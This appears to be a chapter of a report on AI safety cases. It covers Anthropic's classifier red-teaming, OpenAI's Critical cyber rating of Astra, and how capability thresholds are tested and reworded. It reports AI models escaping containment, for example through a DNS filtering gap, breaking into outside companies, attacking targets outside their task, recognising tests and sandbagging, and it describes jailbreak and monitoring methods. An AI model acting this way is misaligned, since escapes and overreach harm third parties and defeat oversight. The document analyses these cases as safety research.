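Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence about attacker effort against its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that its policy uses as a minimum standard. The "constitution" is a written set of rules about which content is allowed. Anthropic trains the filters on example conversations that a language model generates from these rules.

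The first version of Anthropic's classifier system used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. When Anthropic tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 4.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 86 per cent without the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and that running the model took 23.7 per cent more computing power.

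*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a stronger system that needs much less computation. It replaces the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that led to it. This was more robust but took about 50 per cent more computation than the older pair, so a lighter classifier was added to screen exchanges first and pass on only the suspicious ones. In the final design, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity. It adds almost no computation, because the model produces that activity anyway. A second probe and a separate classifier then examine whatever the first one flags.

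Paid red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a weakness as high-risk if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | High-risk weaknesses per million test queries | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 100) |
|---|---|---|
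| Older pair of classifiers | 18.7 (13 found) | about 67 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 (2 found) | 100 |
| Two stages, without probes | 8.8 (5 found) | about 19 |
| Two stages, with probes | lowest of the four | under 2.5 |

The counts of weaknesses are small. Red-teamers sent 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. If it had been no better than the older pair, they would have expected to find about four weaknesses, and would have found two or fewer by luck about one time in five. The evidence on cost is much firmer. The final system adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running a model, assuming the older pair added roughly 24 per cent, as in 2025.

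The final system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic in a trial that did not affect users. That is 500 flags per million exchanges, compared with about 3,800 extra refusals at the 2025 rate. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been dangerous, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be even lower. These figures are for classifiers aimed narrowly at weapons and do not apply to the much broader biology filter that Anthropic put on Fable 5 at launch. But they show that a developer can sometimes improve protection and reduce the burden at the same time.

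In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that drew answers to all eight questions about as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is a strong result, but such jailbreaks may still exist. If testers find them at a steady average rate, 1,700 hours without one is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate as high as about one every 570 hours. Ten people with similar skills could complete 570 hours of testing in a week and a half.

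People more skilled than the paid testers may need less time to find a jailbreak. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without probes, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anyone who bases a safety case on hours of red-teaming therefore has to explain why real attackers will be no better than the testers.

None of these results gives the kind of failure probability for a filter that IEC 61508 requires. The fall from 86 to 4.4 per cent is roughly a 20-fold reduction in successful prompts, while the invented example requires a 200-fold reduction in successful attackers. To calculate the reduction in attackers from the reduction in prompts, the developer still needs to estimate how many attackers there are, how long they persist, and how many its other safeguards will stop.

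### Safety cases for training

A safety case can also cover the danger that a model itself will cause harm. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), a talk about Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Samuel Bowman said the analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced 60 pages covering nine representative routes to catastrophe. Studying a real deployment also revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. The industry may release several models in six months, so developers will probably have to reuse much of each case and concentrate on what has changed.

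OpenAI proposed in September 2026 requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new and complex behaviour.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation must cover alignment training, isolation of the model, and monitoring. A colleague who did not write it then looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If staff do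 not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI must also be ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a flaw, such as a new security hole, that could invalidate the case.

The dissent report addresses a weakness of safety cases, which is that the people who write them usually want the project to go ahead. The pause rules are valuable too, because a safety case can stop being true. But the published guidelines set no limit on risk, so an outsider can check that the reviewers approved a run, but not how much risk they accepted.

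### Are the numbers worth having if they are guesses?

Someone could object that this arithmetic merely makes guesses look scientific. Nobody knows whether 100 people a year or 5 would try to cause a biological catastrophe, and multiplying that guess by several others produces a number that seems more reliable than any of them. The calculation also leaves out attacks that nobody has thought of, and a developer with a model to sell can adjust each guess a little until the total falls below the limit.

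Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree, and verbal assessments do not. A company that releases a model because its risk is "sufficiently minimized" has also made assumptions about how many attackers there are and how many its filter will stop, but has not written them down. Koessler and colleagues point out that every release accepts some level of risk, whether or not anyone states it.

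The reply is right about disclosure, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. The arithmetic can still show which guesses matter. In the invented example, two layers with some shared failures reduced the risk 142-fold. They would meet the limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years if the unprotected model would cause fewer than one every 70 years. Critics then only have to judge whether the true rate is above or below one in 70 years. If almost every expert puts it well below that, the uncertainty does not affect the decision.

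Comparing safeguards requires even fewer guesses. If one filter lets through half as many attackers as another, it halves the risk from that route whether there are 5 attackers a year or 500. So developers can use calculations with some confidence to choose between filters, or to find out whether two layers share too many weaknesses. They have much less basis for using calculations to declare a model safe, because that depends on the absolute risk.

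A developer could still manipulate the calculation, but it can reduce this danger by publishing its limit, assumptions and break-even figures before it tests the model. If it later raises its estimate of how well the monitoring works, or lowers its estimate of how many people would attack, critics can see the change and ask what new evidence justified it.

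## What did companies do when their models reached a threshold?

Anthropic first applied its higher safety level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI reached the top level of its framework in August 2026, with Astra. Neither company was sure at first that its model had crossed the threshold, but both strengthened their safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as the first model under its ASL-3 safeguards. The relevant threshold concerned a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on test tasks that stand in for weapons work, such as acquiring a virus. Some outside red-teamers also told the company that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently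 from any model they had tested before. These findings were evidence of fast progress, but they did not show whether a novice could build a weapon with the model's help, which Anthropic said it was still trying to find out.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that company policy required the stronger safeguards unless Anthropic had established that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. It had established this for Sonnet 3.7 but not for Opus 4. Anthropic had in any case decided after the Sonnet 3.7 launch to apply the stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model, because it expected to need them soon and wanted practice in running them. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same generation as Opus 4, under ASL-2.

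Making such a weapon takes many steps that often fail, so a novice would probably need help repeatedly. Anthropic therefore designed its filters to stop universal jailbreaks, which keep working from one question to the next, rather than to block single facts such as the formula for sarin. At launch the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered four kinds of weapon. Slower classifiers looked for jailbreaks that had succeeded, outside firms watched forums and black markets, and the company paid people who reported serious jailbreaks. It expected to strengthen its filters against a new jailbreak within "days to weeks". The difference matters because anyone can use a published jailbreak until the company fixes it.

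Anthropic also protected the weights with more than 100 security controls. For instance, it required two people to approve access and began to limit how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. The weights are an enormous file, so the limit gives staff more time to notice a theft.

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the standard that these controls had to meet. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders whom no state had recruited, and called the revision minor. It is hard to see why Anthropic made this change, since an employee with legitimate access is an obvious potential thief. Perhaps the company had no practical way to defend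 against its own engineers, which would be a respectable reason to revise the standard. But it made the change just before declaring that it met the standard, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met the old one.

The activation is easy to defend under the balancing test. Anthropic expected only a "moderate" rise in computing costs and false alarms on a narrow range of traffic, and it could exempt vetted users from some of the blocking. Under Alexy's formula, fairly weak evidence can justify a restriction that light. The activation also has a good case under the necessity test, since the filters covered a narrow subject and Anthropic did not add them to the weaker model.

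Whether the safeguards were sufficient is much less certain. Anthropic judged the model robust to persistent attempts at misuse, but it set no numerical limit on the remaining risk. It also said its safeguards included filters that were "consistent across environments", but those filters were not running on its contractors' platforms.

### Four weeks in August

OpenAI began tightening its controls in response to an accident in July, when internal models other than Astra broke into Hugging Face's systems. It paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release, including some of Astra's training.

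After new test results arrived, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical in this field if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only the goal.

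OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, encrypted the weights, moved tests into isolated environments and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. It held back its largest training run until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

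### Was Astra really Critical?

Astra's most striking score, 100 per cent on a test called ExploitBench, is weaker evidence than it looks. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It earns full credit for a flaw if it manages to run code of its choice in any of five attempts, and it does not have to compromise a complete browser. Astra may also have seen some of these flaws in training. On one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead.

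Because of this contamination, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote much less text. It also found and used two flaws the software's maintainers did not know about. OpenAI ran this test with the permissions it gives to vetted defenders, so ordinary users would not get the same results.

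Trials on real software are better evidence. OpenAI's experts supervised them for safety but gave Astra no ideas. Working with up to 64 subordinate agents, Astra broke through a widely used browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a well-protected operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

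Irregular, an outside security firm, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and its own experts had described two. OpenAI still applied the label, though it could have argued that Astra fell short. Anthropic had similarly given Opus 4 the stricter treatment.

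### What stood between Astra and an attack

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra misbehaving on its own. Its best-known figure on misuse is that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent, so it let through nearly five times as many.

Part of that drop may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI chose prompts that were hard for earlier GPT models, written by AI attackers instructed to defeat GPT models. The prompts were also fixed, while a real attacker adapts. Even if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, about half of attackers would get past the refusals within eight tries (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51).

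However, OpenAI ran this test on the model alone, without the classifiers and account bans used in the real product. Four outside organisations attacked the model with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search did find some jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added protections against them.

OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute got different results when they tested whether Astra would stray outside its assigned task. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the shortcut in about 55 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. The Institute ran a similar test with simulated open-source projects. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet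 access, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more clearly. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently elsewhere. But the difference between the two tests suggests that OpenAI's result of zero depended partly on the shortcut it chose. OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less information than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

### What the restrictions cost

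OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions from the general public. With standard access, the model completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a working demonstration of a flaw, compared with 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's scheme for vetted defenders. Defenders use these demonstrations to check whether a flaw is dangerous. At launch, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access for advanced work and planned to expand the scheme later.

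OpenAI also expected other users to face "more friction than we ultimately intend" and warned that its monitors might stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Someone using ChatGPT may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task sent through OpenAI's programming interface stops. The company's 20 per cent estimate for the computing cost of monitoring covered only training and testing. It described the cost for the public release only as "significant". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

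SecureBio, an outside non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent, so wrongful refusals rose from about 1 in 100 to nearly 1 in 20. The cybersecurity safeguards were the ones the Critical rating required, but they came with no similar pair of figures from an outside tester.

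OpenAI came close to conceding that its restrictions were broader than they would eventually need to be. They could still have passed the necessity test in September if nothing narrower was ready. Anthropic defended the launch filter on Fable 5 on the same grounds. Public evidence does not show whether OpenAI's restrictions were sufficient. Its leaders relied on an internal report, and the published summary gives no probability for the disasters it considers, such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software. Outsiders also cannot judge the balance with any confidence. Defenders who lack the full model will fail to repair some flaws that attackers may find, and OpenAI did not estimate how many.

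Anthropic had made a comparable release in June. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes it as a safer version of Mythos, the company's most capable model for cybersecurity, and quotes its head of product management, Dianne Penn, saying the company was "deliberately more conservative". As with Astra, vetted users got more than the public did. But Anthropic rerouted blocked requests to an older model that answered them, which is gentler than stopping the task. Rerouting might not be a safe substitute for stopping when a monitor has just caught an agent deleting files, because the harm comes from letting the task continue.

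### Did the framework work?

On a favourable reading, OpenAI's framework worked as intended when the company held back valuable work and delayed a release after tests raised an alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and that the company had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI reported that the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

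A sceptic would reply that OpenAI set the standard and also judged whether it had met it. The framework contained no Critical safeguards, so the company worked out its own in August and announced on 1 September that it had them.

The order of events also complicates the favourable reading. OpenAI's two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face breach, so the Critical finding cannot fully explain the delay. The finding did lead to the wider monitoring and to the pause on Astra work that did not meet the new rules.

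The breach also raises doubts about where the threshold was set. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, recounts that the models used a previously unknown flaw to escape and then combined several other flaws to break into at least one other company. OpenAI had not rated any of these models Critical. Breaking into one company is less than the definition of Critical requires, but it was still a serious attack that no human had ordered.

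The favourable reading is right that the framework gave OpenAI a reason to stop and strengthen its controls, which the company did at some expense. But the framework didn't determine when OpenAI could carry on, and here the sceptical reading is right. The four-week slowdown might have been too short, or longer than the risk justified.

### The September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release, a research agent that was supposed to be looking up information escaped from an isolated training environment. It reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an account of the incident report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. TechSpot's *OpenAI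 pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI closed the gap at two separate layers and abandoned the training run, even though its reward system already penalised escapes.

The company also paused training, evaluation and tool-using work for its latest models until 1 October. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

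No capability threshold triggered this pause. OpenAI had learned that its containment was weaker than it thought and that an agent would exploit the weakness. Stopping only the faulty run would have been milder, but other environments might have had similar gaps, and OpenAI could not rule that out before checking. ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept working, so the burden fell mostly on the company's own research. On those facts, the wide pause looks necessary at first and reasonably balanced. Outsiders cannot tell whether it needed to last until October, because being "confident" is not a condition they can check.

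In August, by contrast, Anthropic believed that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, 北京商报 reported, Anthropic had also paused inessential training. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models reached real systems because someone had set up the network isolation wrongly.

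On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour. The decision counts against the sceptical view that the company approves whatever it builds. It also shows a safeguard failing on propensity, since a model that is better at finishing its work can be worse at accepting a refusal. But Jain gave no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or by how much GPT-6 Astra had passed four weeks earlier.

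The stage-by-stage safeguards that OpenAI published in November are better suited to incidents like the September escape than a capability threshold is. Isolation has to work from the first day of training, before anyone has tested what the finished model can do.

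## How do proportionality judgments fail when capabilities are uncertain?

A developer that underestimates a model will give it safeguards that are too weak, and one that overestimates it will burden users for little benefit. Both mistakes are easy to make because developers have to infer what a model can do from tests. A test can miss an ability, become too easy to separate safe models from dangerous ones, or go out of date. Even an accurate result is hard to use if the threshold is unclear.

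### Tests that find too little

Weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience hard biology problems to solve on a computer, either with AI models or with only the internet. The AI users were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A developer that judged the danger from the novices' scores would have underestimated what a more skilled user could get from the same models.

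In one test of the models alone, Zhang and colleagues scored every refusal as zero, which would hide any knowledge that a jailbreak could bring out. Anthropic recognised this problem in its first policy in 2023, and also counted any ability that someone could add to a model for less than 1 per cent of its training cost. In 2024 Anthropic dropped such fixed figures and told testers to match the effort it expected from adversaries. The new rule reflects the real threat more closely but is harder for an outsider to check.

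A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, as Astra may have done when it suspected it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the company's misalignment assessment, since models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Test recognition mainly undermines tests of propensity, but a model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when instructed, fail questions about dangerous knowledge while answering ordinary ones normally. The experiment did not show that models do this without being told to.

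### The zone of ambiguity

Much of the quick testing in biology is saturated, meaning that models score so well that the tests no longer distinguish between them. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Before then, companies could cite poor scores as evidence that a model was safe.

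Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risk was low. But the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either, a situation Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". Passing these tests doesn't show that a model's users could do the lab work, since someone who gets a correct answer about growing cells may still contaminate the cultures.

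Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but did not name it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that fits that description and acknowledges help from Anthropic staff. The research organisation Active Site ran the reported trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and two other funders.

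The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, without written protocols, on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitute materials. The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

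The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Share of participants who succeed | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
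| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the core tasks, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure. The AI group did better at growing cells, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

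The result is weak evidence that the models were safe. So few people finished the core tasks that a trial like this would have detected a true doubling of the odds of completion only about 36 per cent of the time. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project, none of which the participants had to do.

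Even so, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. The estimated uplift for the mid-2025 models is well below fivefold.

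The trial's main weakness was its timing. Participants first got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. In all, METR counts four new frontier models during the trial. By the time the researchers published in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

A model can also become more useful after its release, as people build tools for it and learn what it does well. In the trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology tools, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. A novice with such a tool might get past an obstacle that stopped many participants.

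One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for METR, proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that companies run on each model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a frontier developer, but it took four people more than a year. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial shows more risk than the quick tests did, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model's weights.

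### The six-fold safety buffer

A model can also pass a threshold between two tests during training. In 2023 Anthropic tried to prevent this by testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without improvements in method. It also aimed to set its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

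Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and a sixfold buffer puts the warning level at 100. If staff test the model at 99 units and see no warning, they will test it again after a fourfold increase, at 396. By then the model is far above the warning level but still a third below the dangerous one. If the buffer were only threefold, the danger would begin at 300 units, and the model would pass that point before the second test.

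To set such a buffer, testers have to predict how a model's test scores will change over the next sixfold increase in effective compute, and nobody could do this reliably. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

Anthropic then replaced the figure with a requirement to show that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, supported by informal estimates of how further training would affect the results. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left staff too little time to improve the tests.

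Dropping a number that nobody could justify was reasonable, but it made the margin easier to erode. "Sufficiently far" can come to mean less each time a launch is due, without the visible change that cutting six to three would require. The assumption of smooth progress has weakened too. In 2026 Anthropic said its misalignment assessment was also limited because relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

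### Thresholds that change their meaning

Even accurate tests would not show whether a model had crossed a vague threshold. Anthropic has worded its threshold for automated AI research in three main ways in 2026, all meant to identify the point at which AI begins to dramatically speed up its own development.

| Version | When Anthropic would consider the threshold met |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
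| 3.1 (April) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost; or progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and this could lead to further acceleration |
| 3.4 (July) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed significantly, and further acceleration must be likely |

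Readers had found the February wording ambiguous because it could have meant doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress. The two differ because a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

The July change matters if progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose AI used to advance at a speed of 10 and would now slow to 5 without AI's help, but that help keeps it at 10. Progress is then twice as fast as it would otherwise be, which meets the April threshold. The July version would require a speed of 20, double the earlier speed. Anthropic explained that in such a case the trend might continue rather than accelerate, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

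The July wording is better for detecting a runaway acceleration but less useful for deciding how well to protect the model. In the example, the AI researchers make up for all the lost progress, and a thief who stole them would gain an equally valuable tool whether the overall pace was 10 or 20.

On 9 November, Anthropic stated that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this decision on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen in current models. The two statements are compatible because every wording of the threshold except February's allows Anthropic to count expected as well as observed progress. But a threshold that depends on forecasts is even harder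 to check than one that depends on tests.

METR, an outside reviewer, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A reviewer and a company can therefore agree about a model's risk but disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. If the company's safeguards depend on that threshold, the disagreement could affect how well it protects the model.

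Anthropic also changed its threshold for new types of biological and chemical weapons. In February, the threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, it was whether a model could substitute for scarce experts, and damage comparable to that of COVID-19 was enough. The new threshold requires more ability but less harm, so it is hard to tell whether it is stricter.

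Critics argue that OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement comes too late. A model reaches it by working as a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. If "several months" means six, AI would have made two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace by the time a model met the second condition. Critics also complain that OpenAI gives no measure of a generation's improvement.

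The critics are right that OpenAI would need safeguards beyond security controls well before it could confirm that a model was Critical. In OpenAI's defence, a model should reach the High threshold first, but OpenAI requires only security controls for models that are High in self-improvement.

Developers should correct badly written thresholds, even when their models are close to them. A developer could show that a revision is not a way of avoiding safeguards by judging its current model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

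### When should a test result change the decision?

Uncertainty does not always make a decision difficult. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous model would cause a $10 billion loss and a safeguard would prevent $8 billion of it. If the safeguard costs $50 million, it is worth having when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 50 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.6 per cent. If it costs $2 billion, the chance must exceed 25 per cent.

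Before testing, experts put the chance at 5 per cent. The test correctly flags 80 per cent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of harmless ones (its specificity). Bayes' rule gives the chance after each result:

After a clean result: (0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 1.2%

After a positive result: (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%

| Situation | Chance of danger | $50 million safeguard | $2 billion safeguard |
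|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| Clean result | 1.2% | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| Positive result | 30% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

The developer should install the cheap safeguard without waiting for the test, because the result wouldn't change that decision. It should install the expensive safeguard only if the test indicates that the model is dangerous. Running the test is worth up to about $50 million on average, because it lets the developer avoid spending $2 billion on most of the harmless models while still protecting most of the dangerous ones.

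Poor tests change these answers. If weak elicitation halves the test's sensitivity to 40 per cent, a negative result leaves a 3.4 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and a positive result leaves only a 17 per cent chance. The expensive safeguard is then not worthwhile even for a flagged model. A saturated test is worse. If it flags 95 per cent of dangerous models but also 90 per cent of harmless ones, a positive result raises the chance of danger from 5 per cent to just 5.3 per cent. Anthropic describes roughly this situation in biology.

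The 5 per cent starting figure is also a guess, but it does not have to be exact. After a clean result from the original test, the cheap safeguard is worthwhile if the starting figure was above about 2.8 per cent. After a positive result, the expensive safeguard is worthwhile if the starting figure was above 4 per cent. An expert who started at 3 per cent would therefore reject the $2 billion safeguard even after a positive result, so that decision depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure. Alexy's formula would account for the weak evidence through its reliability score, but it would not improve the estimate.

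### Harm that cannot be undone

Expected value is a reasonable guide when a developer makes many similar decisions and can recover from the bad ones, but not when a single loss could make recovery impossible. Suppose each of ten successive models has a 2 per cent chance of causing permanent global disaster, and the benefits of each seem to outweigh its risk. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Few people would accept that total risk, even though someone approved each release. Developers would notice the problem if they set a limit on total risk over several years, but might miss it if they assessed each release separately.

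The $10 billion figure also assumes that people can put a price on the loss. No payment would compensate for human extinction, and a small change in the probability or value assigned to extinction could reverse the result.

Waiting is more valuable when a decision is irreversible. A company that offers a model through its own website can strengthen the filter if a later trial shows a problem, so the public faces the extra risk for perhaps six months. If the company publishes the weights, the trial comes too late because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. It should therefore require much stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before a hosted release, even if its best estimate of the danger is the same.

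Deaths from delayed treatments are as irreversible as deaths from a pandemic. The pandemic risk is greater, since a pandemic could kill millions, but a developer still has to count the deaths that waiting could cause.

### Precaution has risks of its own

Supporters of acting early often appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify inaction against a serious threat. In 2000, the European Commission said it would apply the principle only when a preliminary scientific evaluation gave reasonable grounds for concern. Any measures had to be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, reflect the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and remain open to review as evidence improved. The Commission also warned against aiming for zero risk, which is rarely achievable.

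The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are incoherent. If people must avoid any action that might cause serious harm, they can neither release a new drug that could have dangerous side effects nor withhold it from patients who could die without it. The principle seems to give an answer only when people notice one risk and overlook the other. With a biology filter, people can easily focus on the vivid risk of an engineered pandemic and overlook the risk of slowing the search for a vaccine.

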